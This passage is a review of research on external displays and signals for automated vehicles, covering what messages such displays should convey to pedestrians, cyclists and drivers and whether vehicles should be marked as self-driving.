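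People do not always go by a vehicle's movement when it conflicts with the signal. In another virtual-reality experiment in the same review, a light strip that had always been reliable indicated that the vehicle would stop. The vehicle kept going, and many participants stepped into the road.

Some researchers have tried to make a vehicle's movement more expressive. Sripada and colleagues showed 1,104 people animated clips of a car that shifted sideways in its lane to indicate that it would stop. A shift towards the pedestrian made people expect the car to stop, but the effect was small. Few participants understood the manoeuvre, and many thought the car was reacting to their presence or that the driver or the equipment had made an error.

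*On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent field evidence on displays. The researchers drove a car with a hidden driver around the University of Nottingham campus, with one of three displays or none. The displays were a face that had moving eyes and smiled when the car gave way, an abstract scanning light, and a car icon with the words "Giving Way". The researchers filmed 520 pedestrians and received 64 survey responses.

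Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, 17 had noticed the display before they decided, and 10 said it had influenced them. Asked what had mattered most, respondents named the vehicle's speed, distance or position in just over 80% of their answers and the display in 16%. Yet most of the things the same respondents wanted from future automated vehicles were explicit signals such as gestures, lights or sounds.

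None of the displays made people cross faster. Pedestrians took 8.5 seconds on average in front of the smiling face and 7.6 seconds when there was no display. They also looked longer at the face, and some stopped to take photographs of the car. The delay may have other causes. More than half of the pedestrians filmed met the car while it showed the face, which suggests those drives took place at busier times. A more serious limitation is that the hidden driver gave way to everyone, so no pedestrian needed the display to tell a car that would stop from one that would not.

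In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) got more favourable ratings in virtual reality. They put the same 40 people in the roles of pedestrian, driver and cyclist, with and without a pulsing cyan light band that meant the automated car was giving way. They did not explain the light beforehand.

| Measure | No display | Light band |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safety (−3 to +3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
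| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 |
| Drivers: time before entering the junction | 15.05 s | 13.79 s |
| Cyclists: time before entering the junction | 18.84 s | 20.24 s |
| Pedestrians: time before entering the street | No significant effect of the display | |

Colley and colleagues conclude that a single design can serve all three groups. The ratings support this conclusion, but people's behaviour changed less than their feelings did, and the cyclists became slower. All the participants were aged between 21 and 30. As in Nottingham, the automated car always gave way, so the experiment could not show whether the extra trust would have been justified if the car had sometimes not given way.

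### Weighing the arguments

De Winter and Dodou list three arguments against external interfaces and five in favour. Some of the replies below are theirs, and others follow from the experiments.

| | Argument | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Against | Pedestrians go by movement and often cannot see the driver, so nothing is missing | Drivers' faces matter when a car is close and slow, and people misread movement too |
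| Against | Designers have proposed dozens of displays and disagree even on whether one may tell people to cross | Makers sold indicators for decades before a binding federal standard existed |
| Against | Displays distract, confuse and encourage over-reliance | People get used to a new display after a few encounters, although this is also how over-reliance begins |
| For | The vehicle knows its plan and can announce it before it brakes | Braking earlier conveys some of the same information, and plans change |
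| For | Pedestrians want displays | They may like a display that has no effect on when they cross |
| For | A display can also show who is driving, what the vehicle has detected, or a hazard that others cannot see | Each of these messages needs its own evidence, and people have to learn every one |
| For | Eye contact matters, so driverless cars leave a gap | The gap is mostly confined to cars that are slowing down or waiting, and people can manage without eye contact even then |
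| For | Movement is sometimes unclear, and people get hurt when they misjudge it | A vehicle that reliably detects people and slows down could prevent the same crashes without a display |

There is plenty of evidence that pedestrians want displays. In De Clercq's experiment, 23 of 28 participants ranked no display as the worst option. Opinions in real traffic are milder. After meeting an automated shuttle with a display, 17 of 30 people in a study by Forke and colleagues called the external communication necessary, 8 called it helpful and 5 thought it unnecessary. Only 16 of the 30 felt it had made the shuttle easier to understand or predict.

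Cefkin and colleagues tested a light strip in a busy city. Many pedestrians did not notice it, but most of those interviewed liked the idea. A person's saying she would like a signal therefore does not show that she would see it or that it would help her.

The largest of these trials in real traffic tested a front brake light, which is close to an existing lamp. Monzel and colleagues fitted the light to 102 vehicles at an airport for three and a half months, then questioned 197 staff who had encountered them. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), the staff rated how often they had good experiences with the light at 3.35 and bad ones at 1.99. Airport staff meet the same vehicles every day, so they had more chance to learn the signal than most pedestrians would.

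Habibovic and Davidsson analysed 56 crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists at European intersections. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by wrongly assuming that the driver had seen them. Such evidence is hard to interpret, but De Winter and Dodou take it as a sign that a vehicle's movement alone is unclear and that a display might help.

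A display that lights up when an automated vehicle detects someone would stay dark if the vehicle failed to detect a cyclist. If such displays were optional, like the turquoise lamps in the drafts, the cyclist would have no reason to take the missing light as a warning.

None of these experiments measured how many injuries a display prevents or causes, so there is little direct evidence on whether displays would do more good than harm. The evidence is too weak to justify requiring a new signal for ordinary crossings, where most people already do well without one. It better supports testing displays in situations where people can learn least from a vehicle's movement.

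### Where movement leaves the matter open

At very low speed, a car gives almost no warning that it is going to stop. A car braking at a steady 3 metres per second squared from 50 km/h takes about 32 metres and more than four and a half seconds to stop, so a pedestrian has time to see it slowing. From 5 km/h, the same braking takes about a third of a metre and less than half a second. Until then, she cannot see whether the car will stop for her. She is also close enough by then to see a driver, if there is one, and this is when eye contact made the most difference in the experiment by Onkhar and colleagues.

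A stationary car is even harder to interpret, because the pedestrian has to guess why it has stopped and whether it will stay stopped. The two people who avoided the car at Stanford had this problem, and a signal for "I will stay stopped" might seem to solve it.

Whether a display would help, however, depends on how reliably the car detects pedestrians. Rothenbücher and colleagues had their driver set off again to imitate a vehicle with unreliable detection. A display relying on the same detection would have shown the vehicle's decision without making it more stable. Its message could have changed just as the car moved, leaving the pedestrian no better off.

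In shared space, where people and vehicles mix without a clear division of the road, many encounters are slow and close. Pedestrians who met automated vehicles at demonstrations by the CityMobil2 project in three European cities said they wanted to know whether the vehicle was going to stop, how fast it was going and whether it had detected them. Some of this is hard to signal when a dozen people are walking around the vehicle, because a light that reassures one of them is visible to the others too.

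At a four-way stop, everyone may be stationary at once. Colley and colleagues created a version of this problem in an experiment, using a junction without signs or traffic lights where German priority rules required each of three cars to wait for another. The automated car broke the deadlock by giving way, and with the light band the human drivers entered the junction 1.26 seconds sooner than without it, or about 8%. The effect is modest, but this is one of the few cases in which a display usefully changed what people did.

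An automated car without a display can creep forward to show that it is about to go first, as human drivers do. De Winter and Dodou warn that pedestrians may misread this too. Some may think a human driver has made a mistake, and others may wonder whether the car has been programmed to imitate one.

Two drivers face a similar problem at a narrow passage. *Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario* describes a road with obstacles on both sides, where no rule determines who goes first and the drivers have to negotiate. A human driver who wants to give way might pull in and flash her headlights, though flashing is ambiguous. An automated vehicle can pull in and stop well short of the gap, which leaves the other driver room to pass and is hard to mistake for an attempt to go first. A new signal would be most useful if the other driver had also stopped.

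## What the signal should say, and to whom

Before anyone designs a signal for these slow or deadlocked encounters, someone has to decide whether it should communicate the vehicle's status, its intention, what it has perceived, or an instruction, because a pedestrian should respond differently to each.

### Four messages in one encounter

Suppose an automated car approaches a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, slows down and stops a few metres short of her.

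If the car shows its status, meaning that it is driving itself, the lamp is already on when the car comes into view and does not change as the car slows. A pedestrian can tell that looking for a driver's nod is pointless, but not whether the car will stop.

If the car signals its intention, a light comes on once the system has decided to stop and stays on until the car is about to move. A pedestrian who sees the light learns what the car will do, but not that it is stopping for her.

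A perception light comes on when the car's sensors detect a pedestrian, and the light may follow her as she walks. It shows her that the car has detected her, but she still has to infer whether it will stop, because a car can detect a pedestrian and keep going, as attentive human drivers often do.

An instruction, such as the word "walk" or a zebra crossing projected onto the road, tells a pedestrian what to do without requiring her to infer anything about the car.

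The messages also differ in how much information the car needs to send them accurately. A status message depends only on whether the automated system is driving, and an intention message depends on the system's own plan. A perception message depends on the sensors having detected the right person. "You may cross" is good advice only if the car will wait and nothing else is about to enter the pedestrian's path, including vehicles the car may not be able to detect.

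Researchers call instructions egocentric and statements about the vehicle allocentric. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "Walk" as an example of the first and "Braking" as an example of the second. The "ego" is the pedestrian, since "Walk" describes her action and "Braking" describes the car's. This report uses "instruction" and "statement" from here on.

Some designs combine a statement about the car with an instruction to pedestrians. The longest text message that Bazilinskyy et al. (2022) found, from the Swiss company Rinspeed, reads "CAR SLOWS DOWN. YOU CAN CROSS THE STREET SAFELY NOW". The car can make the first sentence true by braking, but the second is an instruction that also promises the whole street is safe to cross.

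### Which messages people act on

Loew and colleagues (2022), in *Go Ahead, Please!*, compared intention and perception messages on a real street at the Technical University of Munich. They hid the driver of a BMW i3s under a seat cover and told 30 participants that they were testing the accuracy of GPS tracking. As each participant walked a set route, the car approached at 20 km/h, began to brake 7 metres away and stopped 4 metres away. It had a cyan light band around the body and a lamp in the windscreen, which the researchers used in three ways:

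- For intention, the whole band pulsed slowly to mean "I'm letting you go ahead".
- For perception, only the part of the band nearest the participant lit up and followed her, to mean "I saw you".
- For both, the whole band pulsed while the lamp pointed at the participant.

Without a display, participants started to cross 2.30 seconds after the car began to brake. With the intention band they started after 1.41 seconds, with the band and lamp together after 1.54, and with the perception band after 1.71. Participants started significantly sooner than with no display only when the display included the intention message. Loew and colleagues suggest that participants may have needed time to infer from "I saw you" that the car would stop.

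That explanation is plausible, but the three displays did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that intention works better than perception. In interviews, 13 people found the intention band easiest to understand and 13 chose the perception band, though ten found the perception band hardest, against six for the intention band. The car stopped every time, so participants could learn to cross without looking at the lights. If the reported distances are exact, the car stopped in just over a second, and the average participant set off after that even with the display that had the quickest responses. In that case, the displays mostly shortened the wait in front of a stationary car, which fits the evidence that people can learn least from movement at that point.

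Earlier tests of the same designs, which Loew and colleagues summarise, suggest that learning matters as much as the choice of message. In BMW's pedestrian simulator, people crossed equally soon with all three displays until the experimenters explained what they meant, after which the intention band produced faster crossings. In a simulator in Leeds, people who had not learned what the slow-pulsing band meant crossed sooner when the car flashed its headlamps than when it showed the band. This was probably because they were used to headlamp flashes, even though flashes have several contradictory meanings and the band has only one.

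Instructions have done well in direct comparisons with statements about what the vehicle is doing. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) describes an experiment by Eisma and colleagues in which people rated instructions such as "Walk" as clearer than statements such as "Braking" and responded to the instructions faster. Eisma and colleagues explain that a pedestrian reading "Walk" does not have to take the vehicle's point of view before working out what to do.

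Ye and colleagues found the same advantage in virtual reality, but only in part of their experiment. They asked 45 people aged 20 to 28 to cross two lanes of automated cars moving at 14.4 km/h. In each trial, only one lane of cars gave way. Cars in either lane could carry statements, instructions or no display. The table shows how long participants waited before stepping into the near lane.

| Cars with a display | Statements ("Braking", "Driving") | Instructions ("Walk", "Stop") |
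|---|---|---|
| Near lane only | 8.9 s | 7.6 s |
| Far lane only | 9.5 s | 9.1 s |
| Both lanes | 15.0 s | 13.6 s |
| Neither lane | 11.7 s | 11.7 s |

When only the near lane had displays, instructions saved more time than statements. Participants also rated instructions as more useful and satisfying. When both lanes had displays, people took longer than with no displays, whether the cars showed instructions or statements. Ye and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign of mental load, but it could also be sensible caution, since the cars in one lane were not going to stop.

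The results for the far lane are more worrying. Displays on cars in that lane made people step off the kerb more than two seconds sooner, even though the cars in the near lane, which they had to get past first, showed nothing. Ye and colleagues counted participants as misled if they spent unusually little time both watching and waiting for the cars that were not giving way. This happened mainly when cars in the other lane were yielding and signalling that they were, and instructions misled more people than statements did. The measure detects too little checking rather than collisions, but one would expect a person who has just read "Walk" to check too little.

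### Why reviewers prefer statements

In their 2026 review, Tran and colleagues acknowledge that pedestrians sometimes prefer instructions, but they find a consensus among earlier reviews that vehicles should give information rather than advice. They note in their 2024 review that guidance for designers, including ISO's 2018 technical report, increasingly favors information too. The main reason is safety, and another is liability.

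A car that tells a pedestrian to walk can itself wait, but it cannot stop a van in the next lane. A projected zebra crossing has the same problem as a written instruction, because it may lead a pedestrian past the car that projected it and into a lane where traffic might not stop. In an experiment by Holländer and colleagues, described in the 2024 review by Tran and colleagues, signals such as projected crossings from individual cars caused participants to stand longer in the first lane while they waited for the second to clear.

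Eisma's explanation of why instructions are faster also suggests why they are risky. A pedestrian who sees "Stopping" still has to work out whether the car's stopping makes it safe to cross, and she may check the next lane as she does so. If the signal is "Walk", she can skip that step and may cross without checking.

One reply is to let the car take the other lanes into account. In an earlier study, Colley and colleagues proposed an "omniscient narrator", a vehicle that changes its message according to what it knows about the surrounding traffic. This would prevent some bad advice, since the car could withhold "walk" if it detected a van approaching in the next lane. But it might not detect the van in time, and even if it did, it would have to predict whether the driver would stop.

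Pedestrians may also be warier than this argument implies. When Mahadevan and colleagues mixed vehicles with and without displays in virtual reality, participants became more cautious towards those that showed nothing. A pedestrian who treats every vehicle that shows nothing as a possible danger can follow an instruction from one car without trusting the others.

Statements don't remove the problem either, because people treat them as invitations. Dey and colleagues tested four displays in scenes with two pedestrians. According to *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), messages showing that the car was yielding, but not to whom, made participants more willing to cross even when the car was stopping for the other person.

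A statement has the advantage that it can be true for everyone who sees it. "I am stopping" is as true for a bystander as for the pedestrian at the kerb, even if the bystander draws the wrong conclusion from it. "I am giving way" is also a statement, but it may be true for one person and false for another, because the car may be giving way to only one of them. If a standard adds one message beyond status, the safest choice on this evidence is "I am stopping", kept on for as long as the car will stay stopped. It works somewhat more slowly than "walk". The case for choosing it over "I have seen you" is weaker, because the reviews in the 2026 survey by Tran and colleagues often, but not always, put intention ahead of detection.

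### One stopping car, four people

The difference matters more when several people are watching. Suppose an automated car in the lane nearest the kerb slows down for pedestrian A, who is about to cross. Pedestrian B, a few steps behind her, also wants to cross. A cyclist is coming up behind the car, between it and the kerb. A human-driven car is approaching in the next lane in the same direction, and the automated car blocks its driver's view of A.

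Each of them could reasonably draw the following conclusions, some of them wrong.

| Message | Pedestrian A | Pedestrian B | Cyclist | Driver in the next lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am driving myself" | Nobody is going to wave me across | The same | The car is automated, but why is it slowing? | The same as the cyclist |
| "I am stopping" | It is probably stopping for me | It is stopping, so I can follow her | It may be letting someone cross or dropping off a passenger | Something may be in front of it, or I can overtake |
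| "I have seen you" | It knows I am here | It knows I am here too | It knows I am beside it | It has detected me, or somebody I can't see |
| "You may cross" | I can go | I can go as well | Somebody may step out, or I can go first | Somebody may step out, or it is waving me past |

The instruction gives Pedestrian A the clearest answer, but it could hurt her. If she obeys it without looking, she steps in front of the cyclist. If the cyclist brakes in time, she walks out from behind the stopped car into the path of the driver who could not see her. "I am stopping" also leaves her exposed to the cyclist and the driver, but it doesn't signal that the way is clear.

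Designers worry most about pedestrian B. Of the 54 papers in the 2024 review by Tran and colleagues, 30 raise the problem of unclear recipients, about twice as many as raise any other problem involving several road users. But B's position may be less dangerous than A's. If B follows A across, she is in front of a car that has already stopped, and any competent automated system will keep waiting while somebody is there. She is at risk if she sees the message late and steps out just as the car is about to leave, so the message has to end some time before the car moves.

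People can also fail to realise that a signal is meant for them. In a study of light signals in a shared space, most participants noticed the signal but did not think it was for them, although each was the only pedestrian in the scene. A signal that everyone can see may therefore lead B to step into the road while A stays at the kerb.

A perception message, which signals that the car has detected someone, is the hardest to use when several road users can see it. A light on the near side of the car that responds to one road user could convince a nearby cyclist that the car has detected her too. If the car hasn't, she may ride into a gap that it is about to close. An intention message, which signals what the car will do next, gives her less reassurance, so she has less reason to assume that the car has detected her.

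The driver in the next lane would benefit most from knowing that a pedestrian is crossing. None of the four messages, in its simplest form, conveys this, because they are all about the automated car or an unspecified "you". Waymo's walking figure comes closer, since it shows drivers behind the car why it has stopped. A standard limited to the four types could easily leave it out, because it warns about someone other than the car or the driver.

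### Messages for human drivers

Most of this research concerns pedestrians. In their 2026 review, Tran and colleagues counted 424 studies of pedestrians, 73 of drivers and 51 of cyclists, with some studies covering more than one group.

Gao and Martens (2022), in *External HMI for Automated Vehicles*, argue that designers cannot simply reuse pedestrian displays for drivers. A driver has to read the message while controlling a car, often from further away and through glass that may reflect light. At 50 km/h, she travels almost 14 metres in each second she spends working out the message. She also meets automated vehicles in many more situations. A pedestrian mostly needs to know whether a car will stop at one place, whereas a driver may be following, overtaking or merging in front of it.

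Drivers and pedestrians also need different messages. At a narrow passage, knowing that the other vehicle is coming through helps a driver as much as knowing that it will wait. Rettenmaier and colleagues designed a display for the front of an automated car that signals both, using arrows and colours drivers already knew from traffic signs. In an earlier driving-simulator study, they compared a similar display with arrows and lines projected onto the road. Both made the encounters more efficient than no signal, and the display helped more, perhaps because it was easier to see.

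Pedestrian research has tested the message "I am going first" least, because the experimental car so often stops for everyone. The message states the vehicle's intention and needs no added instruction, although the other driver will treat it as an instruction to wait. A vehicle that shows it must still be ready to stop, because the other driver may have missed the message or may already be in the gap.

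The signals that drivers have had to interpret at junctions have mainly been about yielding. Papakostopoulos and colleagues put a light strip on a car's windscreen to show that it was giving way at a real four-way junction. Gao and Martens list this among the interfaces that made interactions more efficient than no display. In the virtual-reality deadlock that Colley and colleagues created, the light band also saved drivers a little over a second. In both cases the signal showed only who would go first, which was what the drivers were trying to work out.

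In lane changes, much depends on when the vehicle signals. Kauffmann and colleagues found that drivers judged another vehicle to be more cooperative and less ambiguous if it signalled early and then waited longer for a response. But an early signal can also mislead. Stoll and colleagues found that drivers were less willing to cooperate when there was plenty of time, because the situation did not seem urgent. Vehicles already have indicators, which every driver understands, to show that they intend to change lanes. An automated vehicle probably gains more by using its indicator at the right moment than by adding a second light with the same meaning.

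### Messages for cyclists

Cyclists are more vulnerable than drivers and have less time than pedestrians to read a signal. They may approach a car from the side or from behind, where they cannot see a display on its front, and they lose speed and balance if they have to stop to interpret a signal.

Colley and colleagues tested the light band in a situation that often endangers cyclists. The participant had priority as she rode straight along a cycle path, while automated cars in the lane beside her turned right across it. The researchers extended the band to all four sides of the car so that she could see the signal.

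As cyclists, participants felt less safe than they did as pedestrians or drivers, and trusted the cars less than they did as pedestrians. With the light, they entered the junction later but looked at the cars more in two of the three versions of the scene. When pedestrians were also crossing ahead, the cyclists first looked at an automated car more than three seconds sooner with the light than without it. The delay is not necessarily a failure, because noticing a car sooner may make a cyclist safer even if it slows her down.

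The light's timing may explain some of it. The band began to blink when the car came to a full stop, and some participants complained that this was too late. A pedestrian may already be standing still by then, but a cyclist who doesn't know whether the car will cut across her has already had to slow down. Colley and colleagues recommend a signal while the car is still three to five seconds away. At 18 km/h a cyclist covers 15 to 25 metres in that time, enough to carry on or brake without hurry. The simulator's bicycle also braked too slowly, which may have made participants more cautious.

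Colley and colleagues' conclusion that one design can serve everyone needs a further qualification. They write that they left the light unexplained to find out whether it was intuitive, but the introductory text in their appendix told participants, before every scenario with the light, that it would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. The experiment therefore shows that people who know what a signal means can use it whether they are walking, driving or cycling, but it doesn't show that they would understand it without an explanation. This matters less for a standard, because the public would have to learn any standard signal.

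A shared signal seems preferable if it works, because the same person may walk, cycle and drive on a single day, and a car with a separate display for each group would confuse all three. Gao and Martens also want one interface that everybody understands, despite the differences they describe. "I am stopping" suits all three groups better than "walk", which is the wrong verb for a driver and probably for a cyclist. But the 2026 experiment did not test whether the groups could also share a signal for "I am not stopping".

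### Addressing one person

If the problem is that everyone sees the message, an obvious solution is to show it only to the person it is meant for. The windscreen lamp in the Munich experiment was a prototype of this idea, with an opening the researchers could narrow so that only a person at a certain angle saw the light. Another prototype uses eyes and dots on a disc to acknowledge several pedestrians, or groups of pedestrians, around the car. Patents from Lyft and Uber describe displays that adapt to a person's position.

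Evidence on directional signals is sparse. Because Loew and colleagues had only one participant present at a time, they left the lamp's opening at its widest and did not test whether it could single somebody out. Even at that width, only 13 people mentioned noticing the lamp, compared with 27 for each version of the band, and three of the 13 took it for a camera. A narrower beam would be even harder to notice for someone standing slightly out of position.

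A beam also cannot separate people standing one behind the other. In the example above, B is behind A, so a light aimed at A could reach them both. The driver in the next lane would see nothing, although she needs to know about A more than B does. A private message keeps the wrong person from acting on it, but it also hides the information from people who could have used it.

A robotaxi also has to signal to the passenger looking for her ride. *Designing Interactions With Shared AVs in Complex Urban Mobility Scenarios* (2024) tested a single low-resolution light display that used colour to identify the rider's vehicle and moving patterns to show everyone what the vehicle was doing. The researchers concluded that this works "to a certain extent", depending on the situation and on how easily people can tell the messages apart. Passers-by may not know that the colour is meant only for the waiting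 passenger, who knows which one to look for.

Phones and augmented-reality glasses can address one specific person. They can also combine information from several vehicles, for example to show the wearer a corridor that is safe to cross. But they help only people who carry the device and have it switched on, and reviewers consider it unrealistic to expect this of every pedestrian. A standard that relied on them would leave out many children, among others.

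Linking the vehicles' own displays would avoid that problem. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) proposes visual displays that work together across vehicles, which could keep a vehicle in the near lane from signalling that it is safe to cross before one in the far lane has confirmed that it will stop. The approach is weaker in mixed traffic because a human-driven car in the far lane cannot send that confirmation, and most cars will be human-driven for many years.

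A display can also adapt to what the pedestrian seems about to do. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, built a system that stays dark unless the car and the pedestrian appear to disagree about who goes first. It uses each side's speed and distance to the point where their paths cross to estimate whether that side is inclined to go or wait. They trained it on 275 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles that drones filmed at German intersections.

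The system turns each inclination into a number between 0 and 1, *s*ₚ for the pedestrian and *s*ᵥ for the vehicle, and calculates a cooperation score:

*s*ᵥ(1 − *s*ₚ) + *s*ₚ(1 − *s*ᵥ)

The score is high when one side is inclined to go and the other to wait. Values of 0.95 and 0.05, for instance, give about 0.9, and the display stays off because the two already agree. The score is low when both are inclined to go or both to wait, and values of 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.18. When the score is low, the car shows "WALK" if it is yielding and "DON'T WALK" if it is not.

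Sun and colleagues tested the adaptive display in virtual reality with 32 people, comparing it with no display and with a fixed display that always came on when the car was 25 metres away. With no display, participants started to cross 6.9 seconds after first looking at a yielding car. This fell to 5.4 seconds with the fixed display and 4.8 with the adaptive one. They also said they paid less attention to the surrounding traffic with the fixed display (6.3 out of 10) than with the adaptive one (7.0) or no display (7.3).

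The adaptive display came on in every trial in which the car yielded, but at a different moment, so the benefit did not come from showing fewer messages to people who were about to cross. When the car did not yield, the display came on in only 17 of 32 trials. These results support careful timing more than they support reading pedestrians' intentions, and a simpler rule about when to signal might achieve some of the same gain.

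The experiment also involved only one pedestrian at a time. With two at the kerb, the system might agree with one and disagree with the other, but it has only one display for both. Because it gives instructions, it also creates a danger that statements would reduce. If a pedestrian hesitates because she has noticed a cyclist or a car in the next lane, the system could conclude from her movement alone that she and the yielding car are each waiting for the other, and tell her to walk.

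## Whether a vehicle should show that it is driving itself

Draft rules cover only one of the four messages, status, even though status does little to help a pedestrian who wants to cross. Some of the best reasons for showing it are unrelated to crossing.

### Three purposes

Supporters of a status lamp give different reasons for wanting one. It might help people nearby predict what the vehicle will do, and it might help police and emergency crews, who need to know whether anyone inside is driving. Many people also feel that the public is entitled to know when a machine is driving, whether or not knowing changes what they do. Most of the 37 cyclists interviewed for *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024) wanted to be able to tell automated vehicles from others, for reasons that ranged from predictability to accountability after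 a crash. A smaller group saw no need, because they trusted the system, feared distraction or preferred to treat all vehicles alike.

| Purpose | Who needs to know | From how far away | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the vehicle | Pedestrians, cyclists and nearby drivers | Far enough to react, so 30 metres or more in town and much further on a fast road | The few seconds of the encounter |
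| Policing and rescue | Police, ambulance and fire crews | Across a junction or from a patrol car, then at arm's length | Minutes, including while the vehicle is stationary |
| Public transparency | Residents, regulators and crash investigators | Distance hardly matters | Months or years |

A lamp suits the first two purposes better than the third. An investigator needs a record from the vehicle showing whether a person or the automated system was driving at the moment of impact, because the lamp may have been off for hours by the time she arrives.

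The September submission on GTB's draft gives only one reason for the lamps that is mainly about the general public, which is social acceptance. The others concern traffic enforcement and emergency vehicles. In the UN discussion a year earlier, however, experts from France, Japan and the European suppliers' association CLEPA wanted the lamps to be visible from all round the vehicle, for pedestrians and other road users as well as the police, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025).

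The police have a good reason to want the lamp, because the sight of the driver's seat can mislead them. HERE Technologies' *Debate worth having* (2022) recounts how an officer in San Francisco signalled to a car that seemed to have no headlights on. He walked up to it and only then found that it was a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside, which then pulled away across the junction. McLoughlin, who wrote the article, expects such surprises to become more likely as the large sensors that now make automated cars recognisable get smaller. A marker lamp would have shown the officer sooner that the car was driving itself, but not that it was about to pull away.

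A Level 3 car poses the reverse problem, because the person in the driver's seat may lawfully be looking at a phone. An officer directing traffic by hand would also want to know, before a car reaches her, whether it has a driver who can follow her signals.

It is less obvious how the lamp would help an ambulance. The crew could plan a way around the car instead of expecting its occupant to pull over or wave them past. But the lamp would not make the car any better at detecting the siren and making room.

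### What the public and the experts want

The public strongly favours some form of identification. *Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 4,860 people in the UK at the end of 2021, and 86% agreed that "it must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself". In the American version of the survey, 79% of 1,890 respondents agreed.

They also put the statement to 80 experts, recruited through their own contacts and specialist online forums. Both reports say that 46% of the experts agreed with it and 61% rejected it, which adds up to 107%, so at least one figure must be wrong. On either figure, the experts were much less keen on identification than the public. The reports put rejection higher still, at 77%, among experts who said they were directly involved in developing the technology. These experts know more about how the vehicles behave, but they also have more to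 lose if a label makes customers or other road users wary.

Regulators can learn less about lamps from the survey than the 86% might suggest. The statement mentioned neither a lamp nor any drawback, and a distinctive body shape or a sign might satisfy many of the people who agreed. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents tended to expect human drivers, and to a lesser extent pedestrians, to take advantage of cautious self-driving vehicles. They also wanted the vehicles to follow the same rules as everyone else. Tennant and colleagues describe this as a desire for self-driving cars to blend in while remaining identifiable.

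Other accountability measures, which a lamp would not provide, were at least as popular. Among the British respondents who answered questions about collisions, 92% wanted all the vehicle's data to go to investigators, and 91% of the whole sample wanted companies to be able to explain what their vehicles had done.

It is also unclear whether a label would make people more comfortable. *Effects of Marking Automated Vehicles on Human Drivers on Highways* (2020) cites an experiment by Rodríguez Palmeiro in which pedestrians who noticed a sign identifying a vehicle as automated felt less safe and more doubtful, but behaved no differently. This finding is a problem if the lamps are meant to increase acceptance.

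### The game of chicken

The best-known argument against marking comes from *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018), which is mainly a game-theory analysis of who gives way at a crosswalk. Millard-Ball compares the encounter to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In his summary for Planetizen, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he writes that pedestrians on most streets yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or looking elsewhere. An automated car is cautious by design, so a pedestrian who knows this can step out and expect it to stop.

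A simple version of the reasoning shows why identification matters. Suppose that crossing at once is worth *g* to the pedestrian, that a collision would cost her *L*, and that *p* is the probability that the car fails to stop. She does better by crossing than by waiting if

(1 − *p*)*g* > *pL*, or equivalently *p* < *g*/(*g* + *L*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collision is 10,000 times as bad for a pedestrian as waiting. She should then cross only when the chance that the car will fail to stop is below about 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that human drivers fail to stop once in 1,000 times and automated cars once in 100,000. If she cannot tell the cars apart, she faces an average of the two risks and should keep waiting until about 91% of the cars on the road are automated. If automated cars carry a lamp that identifies them, she can cross in front of the first one she meets.

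Millard-Ball acknowledges that his argument assumes people can identify automated cars, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*. He expects uncertainty to keep many pedestrians at the kerb while the cars are still rare. The article also mentions Volvo's strategy of leaving its self-driving cars unmarked.

This outcome would not obviously be bad. A pedestrian who steps onto a crosswalk where she has priority is exercising a right she already has. According to UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, he thinks automated vehicles could encourage a shift towards neighbourhoods built around walking, although their disadvantage in these encounters would slow them down in urban traffic and might hold back their adoption. Those drawbacks fall mostly on the passengers and the manufacturer. The danger to the pedestrian is that she may step out without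 considering whether the car has enough distance to brake, which a lamp does not show her.

People have also obstructed driverless cars on purpose. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and in 2024 a crowd there set fire to a Waymo car. These people were not trying to cross the road sooner, so the game of chicken does not describe them. They also did not need a marker lamp to identify the cars, which had bulky sensors and company branding. A lamp would make more difference on a private Level 3 car, which has a person in it and would otherwise look ordinary.

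### Who has to adapt

Another objection is that marking automated vehicles shifts responsibility to other road users. A learner plate is a request for patience, and a marker lamp could become one too. If an automated car brakes for no visible reason and the car behind runs into it, the manufacturer might argue that the lamp was a warning to keep back. Tennant and colleagues note that developers promise vehicles that fit in without much adaptation from other road users. A developer has not fully kept that promise if other people tolerate its car's driving only because of the lamp.

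Learner cars offer some evidence of how drivers treat a marked vehicle. *Effects of Marking Automated Vehicles on Human Drivers on Highways* reports a preliminary Facebook survey of driving instructors in Germany, where marking learner cars is optional. Of the 40 instructors who gave usable answers, 52.5% preferred to drive unmarked, 27.5% favoured marking and 20% noticed no difference. Some said that other drivers were more considerate towards a marked car, but 27% reported less consideration and riskier behaviour, such as cutting in too closely. These were volunteers' impressions, and drivers may treat a learner differently from a machine. Still, they give reason to doubt that marking an automated vehicle will make other drivers more considerate.

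The main experiment tested whether a label helps people understand odd but lawful driving. In a simulator, 38 drivers followed an automated car in three situations, with and without a cyan light strip in its rear window. After roadworks, the car stayed at 60 km/h because no sign had ended the limit. In a traffic jam, it left such large gaps that other cars kept pulling in ahead. On an open motorway, it indicated for a lane change that it never made.

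The strip changed neither the drivers' ratings of the car nor how they drove. In the lane-change scenario, most of them had expected the car to behave differently, whether or not it was marked. This is roughly what one would expect, since a driver who knows that the car ahead is automated still does not know why it is indicating or what it will do next. Even so, 66% of participants said they would prefer automated cars to be marked, most often because a marking would make the cars' behaviour easier to judge.

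### How drivers treat a marked car on the road

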